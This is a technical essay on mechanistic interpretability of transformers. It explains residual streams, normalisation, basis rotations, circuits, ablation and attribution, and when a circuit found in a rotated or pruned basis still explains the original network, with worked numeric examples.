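# Circuits and attributions in a changed basis: do they still explain the original network?

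## Bases, circuits, ablation and attribution in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, as far as researchers can work out the steps from the network's weights and internal values. Developers design the training process that sets the weights, but they don't specify the steps themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal.

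A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has obvious parts such as layers, attention heads and neurons, but these seldom have one clear job each. Researchers therefore often rewrite the network's internal values in new coordinates and look there for parts with clearer jobs.

### The transformer block

A language model cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each token the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and every layer works by reading from it and adding to it. If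 r is the residual stream on entry to a block, the block computes

```
u  = r + Attn(Norm(r))
r' = u + MLP(Norm(u))
```

Attn is the attention layer, the only place where information passes from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Norm is a normalisation layer, and the two Norm layers in a block have separate learned parameters. After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by a final matrix to get a number, called a logit, for each token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

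An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. With x_j for the normalised stream at token j, a head computes its output at token i in three steps:

```
v_j = W_V x_j          a value vector for each token
z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j     a weighted mix of the value vectors
o_i = W_O z_i          the head's contribution to the stream
```

The weights A_ij form the attention pattern. Each head computes them by comparing the query vector at token i with the key vector at token j, then applying a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The outputs of all heads add up, so it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution.

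The MLP, leaving out its constant terms, is

```
h      = φ(W_in x)
MLP(x) = W_out h
```

where φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It acts on each coordinate of h separately. Those coordinates are the neurons.

That leaves the normalisation layers, which come in two common forms:

```
LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i · (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b_i
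RMSNorm(x)_i   = g_i · x_i / √(mean(x²) + ε)
```

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's d coordinates, and mean(x²) is the average of their squares. The gain g_i and offset b_i are learned for each coordinate. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero when the vector is close to zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm as a substitute for LayerNorm that takes less computation. Their formulas have no ε, and they note that the two layers coincide when μ is zero. Multiplying x by ten leaves the output exactly unchanged without ε and nearly unchanged with it. The denominator, called the normalisation scale, depends on all the coordinates, so changing any one of them can change every output coordinate.

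### Bases and rotations

A basis is a set of d directions b_1, ..., b_d such that every vector is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates, the list of numbers that represents it in that basis. A rotation multiplies the coordinates by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning QᵀQ = I. This changes the coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles the same. Reflections also count as rotations here.

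The vector with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5. In the basis formed by the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same vector has coordinates (5, 0), so it has one nonzero coordinate instead of two. Setting the second coordinate to zero shortens the vector from 5 to 3 in the original basis but leaves it unchanged in the new one.

Elhage and colleagues point out that, ignoring normalisation, one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The MLP's hidden layer cannot be rotated freely in this way because φ acts on each coordinate separately. This makes the neurons a privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture singles out.

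Neurons are often not the natural parts of a network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

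If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. They have tried principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which can each find at most d directions. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features, have no such limit. Bricken and colleagues used them to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Researchers call such a set a basis, although strictly speaking it isn't one, because the same vector can have many sets of coordinates.

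### Circuits and ablations

Whichever basis is used, the next step is to look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. The components are the nodes of a graph and may be heads, neurons or features. An edge runs from one node to a later node that takes its output as input. Subject–verb agreement is a standard test case. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the researcher wants to know which nodes and edges produce that preference.

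The main tool is ablation, which means replacing a component's value during a run and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the value with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over some set of prompts. Interchange ablation, which many papers call resampling, replaces it with the component's value on another prompt, such as "The parent".

An ablation of a node hits everything downstream of it. Edge ablation is finer. Suppose an earlier component contributes the vector s to the residual stream, and s* is the replacement. To ablate only the edge from that component to one later reader, the researcher lets this reader see

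```
r − s + s*
```

while every other component goes on seeing r. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, prefer edges for this reason: a list of nodes alone cannot tell apart two circuits that keep the same components and wire them differently.

No replacement value is neutral. Zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal use, so the later layers then compute on inputs unlike any in training. The same can be true of an average. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports this objection to mean ablation, and also the objection that it removes variation the model may depend on for its performance. Interchange ablation uses values from real runs, but it cannot detect what the two prompts have in common. The same paper gives the example of prompt pairs about code in which both prompts use the same variable name. Swapping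 activations within such a pair will never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end.

### Attribution

A model can have millions of nodes and far more edges, and a separate run for each ablation is slow. Attribution replaces the runs with a calculation. Let m be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and let v be one variable inside the network, with value v(x) on the original prompt and v(x*) on the comparison prompt. Then

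```
attribution(v) = (v(x) − v(x*)) · ∂m/∂v
```

estimates how much m would fall if v(x*) took the place of v(x). When researchers use the formula this way they speak of attribution patching. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient ∂m/∂v for all variables at once. The price is that the estimate treats the network as a straight line between the two values, which it is not; integrated gradients, a costlier variant, averages the gradient along the path from one value to the other.

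Edges have attributions too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the weight of an edge in its attribution graphs as the activation of the source feature times the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. The calculation holds attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed at their values from the original run. Under that restriction, the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its input, so the attributions exactly decompose the network with those parts fixed, rather than the full network.

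### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit C, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The formula that many later papers follow comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024):

```
faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
```

M is the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, with every node ablated. A companion score runs the test the other way round, by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model, written C̄, in place:

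```
completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
```

Suppose the full model favours "are" over "is" by 4.0 logits, and by 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone reaches 3.3, and the model without the circuit reaches 0.85. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80, and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.10. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a low completeness score is good. "Completeness" also has an older meaning. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which researchers knock out random parts of the circuit and check that the circuit and the full model still behave alike.

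The faithfulness score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) average the numerator and the denominator over many prompts before dividing, so overshoot on one prompt can hide a shortfall on another.

A circuit's score also depends on the baseline. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the empty condition ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons, whereas the circuit condition leaves the neurons before layer 16 and all attention heads untouched. The circuit's score therefore includes whatever those untouched parts achieve without the later neurons.

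The scores can also be used to compare bases. A basis is better if fewer nodes are needed to reach a high score. Arora and colleagues made this comparison for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Circuits made of neurons, the coordinates of h, were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output W_out h, even though the output is just h multiplied by one matrix. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons came close to ideal scores, roughly the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed to do the same. So, at least for short template sentences, the case for leaving the neuron basis is weaker than the existence of polysemantic neurons suggests.

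Geng and colleagues tested how reliably such a score picks the better of two circuits. They took published circuits, swapped some components for others while keeping the size the same, and counted how often a faithfulness measure gave a better score to the circuit that agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. (Their measure compares whole output distributions by KL divergence, instead of using the ratio above.) On a task about comparing years, where a circuit gets credit for naming a later year, this happened in 4.4% of pairs under interchange ablation and in 53.4% under zero ablation. Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit can score well by handling the replacement values. The comparison between ablation methods is not fully independent, since they also measured performance on new prompts under interchange ablation.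 Still, the ranking of the same circuits changed when only the replacement value changed.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Everything so far concerns behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a circuit is commonly considered faithful if ablating it damages the behaviour and if the circuit alone, with replacement values everywhere else, reproduces the behaviour. A circuit can meet this standard even if the explanation built on it describes steps that the network doesn't perform.

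A transcoder is a small network with sparse features, trained to predict a layer's output from its input. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of one that computes its output differently from the original network, much as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps. Olah trained the transcoder on a network that only computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects that point and outputs the answer for it, a step the original network doesn't have. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and the network is tiny, but the example shows that a transcoder can learn a mechanism absent from the original.

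An explanation is mechanistically faithful if the steps it names are ones the original network carries out. The transcoder lacks this property, which is harder to measure than to define. Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement network that matches the original exactly on one prompt. They warn that this match does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they also disturb both networks to see whether they respond alike. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which removing any combination of supposedly unimportant components must not change the output. Trying all combinations would take far too many runs, so the method samples some at random and searches for the most damaging ones. These tests rule out more wrong explanations than a single faithfulness score does, but they still only compare responses, and two different mechanisms may respond alike to every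 disturbance tried.

If researchers rewrite a network in a new basis and find a circuit there that passes its ablation tests or accounts for most of the attribution, does that circuit explain the original network? What conditions must the rewriting, the ablations and the treatment of normalisation meet for it to do so?

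## When a network in a new basis computes the same function

A rewriting of a network in new coordinates is exact if it gives the same output as the original on every input. Let C be an invertible matrix and let y = Cx be the new coordinates of an activation vector x. The rest of the network is still defined in terms of x, and there are two ways to adapt it to y.

The simpler way is to absorb C into the neighbouring weight matrices. If a matrix W reads x, then

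```
W x = (W C⁻¹)(C x) = (W C⁻¹) y
```

so the researcher replaces W with W C⁻¹. A matrix V that writes x becomes C V. The new network has the same layers as the old one, with different numbers in its matrices. But C and C⁻¹ have to meet in order to cancel, and a nonlinear step between the writing matrix and the reading matrix can keep them apart.

The alternative is to wrap the nonlinear step f, which means undoing the change of basis just before f and reapplying it just after:

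```
f'(y) = C f(C⁻¹ y)
```

Wrapping is exact for any invertible C and any f, more or less by definition. The price is that f' usually no longer acts coordinate by coordinate, even if f does. Let f be ReLU and let C be the 45-degree rotation

```
R = (1/√2) · [ 1  −1 ]
             [ 1   1 ]
```

If y = (1.41, 0), undoing the rotation gives (1, −1), ReLU turns this into (1, 0), and rotating again gives (0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate changes from zero to 0.71 purely because of the first coordinate. In the original coordinates, ReLU never lets one coordinate affect another. A circuit diagram in the new coordinates therefore needs links that the original step doesn't have, although the network's output is exactly the same. The Local Interaction Basis, a proposal for coordinates with few links between layers, accepts these extra links.

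Absorbing the matrix C avoids the extra links, but it works across a nonlinear step f only if f commutes with C, meaning f(Cx) = C f(x). In that case, f' is the same as f.

### RMSNorm and rotations

Every component that reads the residual stream does so through a normalisation layer, so normalisation is the first obstacle. RMSNorm computes G n(x), where n(x) is the vector x divided by its normalisation scale and G is the diagonal matrix of learned gains. The next weight matrix W turns this into W G n(x). Replacing W with WG and deleting the gain leaves this result unchanged, so only n remains to deal with.

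Let Q be a rotation. The average of the squared coordinates is ‖x‖²/d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and rotations preserve length:

```
‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

n(Qx) = Qx / √(‖Qx‖²/d + ε) = Qx / √(‖x‖²/d + ε) = Q n(x)
```

So n commutes with every rotation, and the constant ε does no harm.

The gain has to be folded into the next matrix before the rotation, because stretching each coordinate by its own factor and then rotating is generally different from rotating and then stretching. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof, but replaces the vector of gains with a single number, which commutes with any rotation, so that a user can send secretly rotated vectors to a server that runs the model. This replacement changes the model, and after fine-tuning, its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.4% higher.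 Folding the gain into the next matrix doesn't change what the model computes and needs no training.

For x = (3, 1), the mean of the squares is 5, so leaving out ε, n(x) = (3, 1)/√5 = (1.342, 0.447). The rotation R sends x to (1.414, 2.828), whose squares are 2 and 8, with the same mean of 5. Normalising this rotated vector gives (0.632, 1.265), and rotating n(x) gives the same result, as expected.

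If we replace the rotation with the matrix S that doubles the first coordinate, x becomes (6, 1). The mean of the squares is 18.5, and normalising gives (1.395, 0.232). Halving the first coordinate to undo the stretch gives (0.697, 0.232). This still points in the direction of (3, 1), but it is only 0.52 times as long as the correct answer. For x = (1, 3) the factor is 0.88. In general the factor is ‖x‖/‖Sx‖, which changes with the input, so no fixed matrix later in the network can correct the error.

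The same comparison shows that rotations are the only matrices that commute with n. Since n(Cx) and C n(x) are both multiples of Cx, they agree for all x only if ‖Cx‖ = ‖x‖ for all x, that is, only if C is a rotation. (Multiplying all coordinates by one positive number is also harmless if ε is negligible, because the division cancels it.) Wrapping still works for S. The wrapped step halves the first coordinate of (6, 1) before it computes the scale, so it gets the correct value, √5, and divides (6, 1) by it. The result is exact, but the step is no longer an RMSNorm, because it weights coordinates differently when it measures size.

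### Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm

Even a rotation or reflection of the basis can change the function LayerNorm computes. Without gain, offset or ε, LayerNorm maps (1, 2, 3), which has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.816, to (−1.225, 0, 1.225). Reflecting the input by flipping the sign of its first coordinate gives (−1, 2, 3), which has mean 1.333 and standard deviation 1.700, and LayerNorm maps this to (−1.373, 0.392, 0.981). Flipping the first coordinate back gives (1.373, 0.392, 0.981) instead of the original output. The first coordinate has the wrong sign, which is a worse error than a wrong length.

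The culprit is the subtraction of the mean. It removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), and most rotations move that direction somewhere else. In matrix form, with **1** for the vector of ones,

```
LayerNorm(x) = G n(Mx) + b,     M = I − (1/d) 1 1ᵀ
```

where M subtracts the mean. The formula holds because the variance of x is the mean square of Mx.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a method for shrinking language models, removes the obstacle by moving the linear parts of LayerNorm elsewhere in the network. It multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by M, including the embedding, which supplies the initial vector for each token. Every contribution to the stream then has mean zero, and so does their sum, so the later subtraction is unnecessary. The gain goes into the next matrix W, as before, and the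 offset b adds a fixed vector Wb to the next layer's constant terms. Only n remains between the blocks.

This conversion removes the average of the stream's coordinates but leaves the output unchanged, because every LayerNorm already subtracted that average before any component could read it. Some of what a researcher might measure in the original stream can therefore be irrelevant to the model's output purely because of the architecture.

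### The invariance theorem

With the normalisation layers reduced to n, Ashkboos and colleagues prove that a single rotation Q can run through the whole network. In the column notation used here, the replacements are:

```
embedding                          E  →  Q E
matrices that read the stream      W  →  W Qᵀ
matrices that write to the stream  V  →  Q V
constants added to the stream      c  →  Q c
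unembedding                        U  →  U Qᵀ
```

The proof shows that wherever the original stream is r, the new one is Qr. This is true at the embedding. At each block, normalisation gives n(Qr) = Q n(r), so a reading matrix computes W Qᵀ Q n(r) = W n(r), as before. Everything inside the block therefore keeps its old value, and the writing matrix adds Q times the old contribution to the stream. The sum is again Q times the original sum. At the end, the unembedding, which is the model's final matrix, cancels the last Q, leaving the output unchanged.

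The rotation changes the residual stream's coordinates but not the queries, keys, attention patterns, neuron activations or logits. A circuit made of MLP neurons is therefore the same in both networks, but a circuit made of individual stream coordinates is not, because those coordinates now stand for different directions.

Engineers also use this theorem outside interpretability. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses it to store models with 4-bit numbers. A few coordinates of a language model's activations have far larger values than the rest, so coarse rounding causes large errors. QuaRot multiplies the residual stream by a randomised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size, which spreads each large value over many coordinates. This removes the outliers in Llama 2 7B. If the arithmetic is precise enough, the rotation doesn't change the output,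 so the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the rounding.

The two networks compute exactly the same function over the real numbers, but rounding on a computer can make their outputs differ. In the SliceGPT work, computing the rotation matrices in single precision instead of double precision led to a discrepancy in the final accuracy. A careful researcher will therefore still run both networks and compare their outputs.

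Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, while studying how someone might disguise a copied model. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, rewrote it with rotations and new gains, and compared it with Llama 2. A similarity score based on the weights fell from 1.0 to 0.16, near the 0.09 to 0.13 for models with separate origins. A score comparing the two models' output distributions, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, stayed at −10.874.

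### A separate basis for each layer

The theorem uses one Q throughout, but the most useful basis may differ from layer to layer. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the directions in which the stream varies most differed between blocks, so they gave each block its own rotation.

A block that reads in basis Q₁ and writes in basis Q₂ is no problem, since its matrices can absorb both. The trouble is the skip connection, the path on which the stream passes the block unchanged. It carries Q₁r, and the block's contribution arrives as Q₂ times something, so the two cannot be added until the skip connection applies

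```
Q₂ Q₁ᵀ
```

The product Q₂Q₁ᵀ can't be merged into a neighbouring matrix, because the original network has no matrix on that path. It remains as an extra d × d multiplication at every change of basis. This adds only a little computing time for compression, but it is a bigger problem for circuits. In the original coordinates, coordinate 7 of the stream goes straight to coordinate 7 after the block, whereas Q₂Q₁ᵀ will usually connect it to all the others. Those connections come from the choice of bases and don't reflect anything the model learned, since the original path only copies.

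### Which changes each space allows

The residual stream is only one of the spaces in which a transformer holds vectors. The matrices on either side can absorb quite different changes in the others:

| Space | Changes that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, with RMSNorm and the gain folded away | Any rotation, if it is the same in every layer |
| Queries and keys of one head | Any invertible matrix on the keys, with its inverse transpose on the queries |
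| Queries and keys with rotary position encoding | A rotation within each pair of coordinates |
| Values of one head | Any invertible matrix, with its inverse in the output matrix |
| MLP neurons | Reordering; with ReLU, also multiplying a neuron by a positive number |

Attention allows the widest range of basis changes of any part of the network. A head uses its queries and keys only to compute the scores qᵀk. For any invertible matrix M, replacing k with Mk and q with (M⁻¹)ᵀq leaves every score the same, because qᵀM⁻¹Mk = qᵀk. The head then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors. This sum is linear, so multiplying the values by an invertible matrix N also multiplies the sum by N, and including N⁻¹ in the output matrix cancels it.

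Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that two sets of weights define the same multi-head attention layer only if they are related by such matrices M and N in each head and a reordering of the heads. The theorem assumes that the matrix products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V have the full rank that the head size allows, and that no two heads share the same query-key product. Tran and colleagues note that randomly initialised weights generically meet these conditions. The result also means that mixing heads changes the layer's function. A researcher can absorb a rotation within a head into the weights, but not one that mixes the value coordinates of two heads.

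Many current models, the Llama family among them, use rotary position encoding, which Tran and colleagues' version of attention doesn't include. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If P(t) is this operation at position t, the score between a query at t and a key at s is

```
qᵀ P(t)ᵀ P(s) k
```

Rotating both q and k by a matrix O now puts Oᵀ and O on the outside of P(t)ᵀP(s), and they cancel only if O commutes with that product. Yukhimchuk and colleagues show that it does if O rotates within the same pairs of coordinates as the encoding, because rotations of the same plane commute. A rotation that mixes pairs usually does not commute with the encoding. Zhu and colleagues list arbitrary rotations of queries and keys among the changes that preserve a Llama model's output, but their proof leaves out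 the rotary step, so this claim is too broad as stated.

QuaRot gets around the restriction by rotating queries and keys after the position encoding, as a separate operation while the model runs. It treats the MLP similarly. The hidden vector h first goes through the nonlinearity in its own coordinates, and only then does a Hadamard matrix H rotate it, with the inverse folded into W_out:

```
W_out h = (W_out Hᵀ)(H h)
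```

This change of basis preserves the network's function exactly for any rotation H. It expresses the MLP's activations in new coordinates after the nonlinearity, but the nonlinearity still operates in the original coordinates.

Since φ acts on each neuron separately, reordering the neurons before φ has the same effect as reordering them after it. With ReLU, the same is true of multiplying a neuron by a positive number; for example, ReLU(2h) = 2 ReLU(h). It is not true of the 45-degree rotation, as the example with (1, −1) showed. Llama's MLPs multiply the output of φ by the output of a second matrix, which has no nonlinearity of its own. Zhu and colleagues point out that one can therefore scale this second matrix by any nonzero number and divide W_out by the same number without changing the function.

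### Privileged bases

The list makes the term "privileged basis" more precise. A space has a privileged basis if the architecture allows its axes to be reordered or rescaled but not mixed. MLP neurons have one. *AERO* (2024), a paper on running language models privately, points out that removing the MLP's nonlinearity lets its hidden space rotate freely. The values of an attention head have no privileged basis. The query-key space with rotary encoding is in between, because the encoding fixes a set of planes but not the axes within each plane.

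By this definition the residual stream has no privileged basis either, even in a model with LayerNorm. LayerNorm's gain scales each coordinate separately, and its mean subtraction removes the component along the all-ones vector, but both operations are linear and the conversion moves them into the weights.

Symmetry in the architecture doesn't guarantee symmetry in the trained weights, though. QuaRot removes outliers from the residual stream with a random rotation, which wouldn't work if the stream's own axes were no different from random directions.

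de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured whether the axes carry meaning as well. They took 12 models from six families and recorded the stream's response to 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model they looked up the best-correlated coordinate of another, using some of the sentences, and computed the correlation on the rest. Then they rotated one of the streams at random and repeated the procedure. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference.

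A random rotation lowered the average correlation between models slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also better matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences (0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in the other). The same was true for linguistic properties such as grammaticality and emotional tone, although for emotional tone only 9 of the 12 models showed the effect. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes for every model and every target, mostly by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical".

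They also followed Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, in five sizes. The advantage of the original axes was 0.003 at random initialisation, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end of training, so training produces most of the preference. One possible cause is Adam, the usual optimiser, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. Another is that a stream coordinate inherits the tuning of a few MLP neurons that write to it strongly. De Varda and colleagues tested neither explanation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) had earlier suggested a third, that the skip connections tie the basis to the input embedding.

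The finding fits poorly with *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of why separately trained networks become alike, which derives privileged axes for other parts of the transformer but none for the stream's coordinates. The conflict is modest, though, because the gap is only 0.02. The measurement is also correlational, so it doesn't establish that later layers use the stream one coordinate at a time. De Varda and colleagues read out linguistic properties from a few coordinates, but they did so with regressions they fitted themselves, not with the model's weights.

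Some directions may be special for reasons unrelated to the axes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) proposes using the direction of the model's own prediction as a reference for describing the residual stream. Such a direction rotates with the rest of the network, so it is available in any basis, unlike the numbering of the coordinates.

Rotating the residual stream in circuit work needs no special justification, because the rotated network computes exactly the same function and there is only weak reason to treat the stream's original axes as the natural ones. Rotating the neurons would need a much stronger justification.

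### Dropping directions

Researchers usually do more than rotate the basis, because once the new coordinates are ranked by importance, it is tempting to discard the least important ones.

After the LayerNorm conversion, the residual stream always has mean zero. In a basis that includes the all-ones direction, the coordinate for that direction is therefore zero on every input, and deleting it doesn't change the function the network computes. Deleting any other coordinate replaces a value that is sometimes nonzero with zero, so the theorem no longer applies.

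SliceGPT measures how much deleting coordinates in a new basis degrades a model. For each block, Ashkboos and colleagues run sample text through the model, find the principal components of the stream, rotate to them, and delete the coordinates with the smallest average squared value (which equals the variance when the mean is zero). The rotation alone leaves the perplexity of Llama 2 70B at 3.32. Deleting 10% of the coordinates raises it to 3.69, and deleting 30% raises it to 5.05. For the 7B model, the corresponding perplexities are 5.47, 5.89 and 8.12. The researchers also tried deleting the weight-matrix columns or rows with the smallest norms without rotating first, and a few deletions raised perplexity into the thousands. So the choice of basis strongly affects what a deletion does, even though the rotation alone doesn't change the function the network computes.

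Low energy also doesn't guarantee that a direction can be removed safely, because later layers may amplify small variations along it. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3.2 3B by perturbing the residual stream by the same amount in various directions. The change in the output depended on the direction, and it was generally larger for directions they had estimated to be sensitive.

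Their method scores a direction u of length one by

```
(uᵀ C u) · (uᵀ H u)
```

In this formula, C is the average of xxᵀ over the sample text, so uᵀCu is the energy along u. H measures how sharply the output distribution changes when the stream moves a little, so uᵀHu is the sensitivity along u. SliceGPT's criterion is the special case in which the output is equally sensitive to movement in every direction. Thrash and colleagues ignore interactions between tokens and between layers to keep the calculation manageable.

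Choosing which directions to remove with the corrected criterion damages the model much less than using SliceGPT's. Removing 30% of the directions from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity from 11.76 to 57.17 with SliceGPT's criterion and to 30.14 with the corrected one. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 10% gave a KL divergence from the original output distribution of 0.75 with SliceGPT's criterion and 0.40 with the corrected one.

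A divergence of 0.40 is still well above zero, and this was the mildest setting they tried. A researcher who drops directions before looking for circuits is studying an approximation of the network, as with a sparse autoencoder, and has to measure the error at the model's output. Measuring how much of the activations' variance the remaining directions explain is not enough, because two deletions that remove the same small amount of variance can change the output by very different amounts.

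## What an ablation in the new basis does to the original network

Let y = Qx be the coordinates of an activation vector x after a rotation Q, and let q_k be the k-th row of Q. The k-th new coordinate is then y_k = q_k·x. Setting it to zero and rotating back gives

```
x' = x − q_k (q_k·x)
```

The ablation subtracts the part of x that lies along q_k and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Setting the coordinate to c instead of zero gives x' = x + q_k (c − q_k·x). A researcher can make either edit in the original model without building the rotated one.

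Suppose x = (3, 1) and the next layer computes x₁ − x₂, which is 2. In the rotated basis q₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and q₂ = (0.71, −0.71), x has coordinates (2.83, 1.41).

| Coordinate set to zero | Resulting vector, in original coordinates | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2 |
| First original | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Second original | (3, 0) | 3 |
| First rotated | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Second rotated | (2, 2) | 0 |

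Zeroing the second original coordinate raises the readout to 3, because that coordinate contributed negatively to it. Zeroing the second rotated coordinate removes the difference between x₁ and x₂, the only quantity the next layer reads. Each of the four ablations is a different, legitimate experiment on the same network.

### When the translation holds

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical account of when two causal models describe the same system, proves a general version of this for any one-to-one change of variables. Every ablation in the new variables matches a definite operation on the original model that computes the original values, converts them to the new variables, overwrites the chosen ones, and converts back. This operation usually doesn't set any original coordinate to a constant. For example, zeroing the second rotated coordinate turns (3, 1) into (2, 2) but (5, 1) into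 (3, 3).

The same work gives the example of a small network that computes the logical AND of two binary inputs but stores them in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. The hidden values are (0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (1.28, 0.60) for (1, 1). Copying the first hidden value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives (1.28, 0.94), and the output stays at 0. Undoing the tilt recovers the inputs as the hidden values, so the same swap then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1) and the output changes to 1. Someone who tried the swap only in the original coordinates might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store its first input as a separate variable.

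A conversion that is exact on every input may not be exact under ablation, because ablations can create activation vectors that no input produces, and the two networks must give the same output on those vectors too. Absorbing a rotation into the weights meets this condition, but converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm, as described above, may not. If the original stream is (1, 2, 3), the converted stream is (−1, 0, 1), and normalisation gives the same result for both. Zeroing the first coordinate in each network makes the results differ, because LayerNorm maps (0, 2, 3) to (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07), whereas RMSNorm maps (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1.73). The mismatch disappears if the ablated direction is perpendicular to the all-ones vector. A researcher can therefore make the all-ones direction one axis of the new basis and ablate only the others.

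### Reading and writing directions

If an invertible matrix C that isn't a rotation takes the place of Q, two sets of vectors share the role of the q_k. The rows of C, written a_k, produce the coordinates, since y_k = a_k·x. The columns of C⁻¹, written b_k, are the basis vectors that rebuild x from its coordinates:

```
x  = y₁ b₁ + y₂ b₂ + ... + y_d b_d
x' = x − b_k (a_k·x)        after zeroing y_k
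```

We call a_k the reading direction and b_k the writing direction. They are the same when the change of basis is a rotation. For other changes of basis they can differ, and a_k depends on the whole basis because it must be perpendicular to every writing direction except b_k.

Take x = (3, 1) again, with the readout x₁ − x₂. Keep the first basis vector at b₁ = (1, 0) and vary only the second:

| Second basis vector b₂ | First coordinate of x | Vector after zeroing that coordinate | Readout |
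|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0 | (3, 1) | 2 |

The ablated feature writes along (1, 0) in every row, but the ablation subtracts 3, 2 or 0 units along that direction. So "ablating the feature along (1, 0)" does not fully describe an experiment unless the reader also knows the rest of the basis.

Coordinates with the same reading direction can also have different writing directions. The second coordinate has reading direction (0, 1) and value 1 whether b₂ is (0, 1) or (1, 1), but zeroing it leaves (3, 0) in the first case and (2, 0) in the second. A researcher who looks at which inputs make a coordinate large learns only about its reading direction, and the effect of an ablation also depends on its writing direction.

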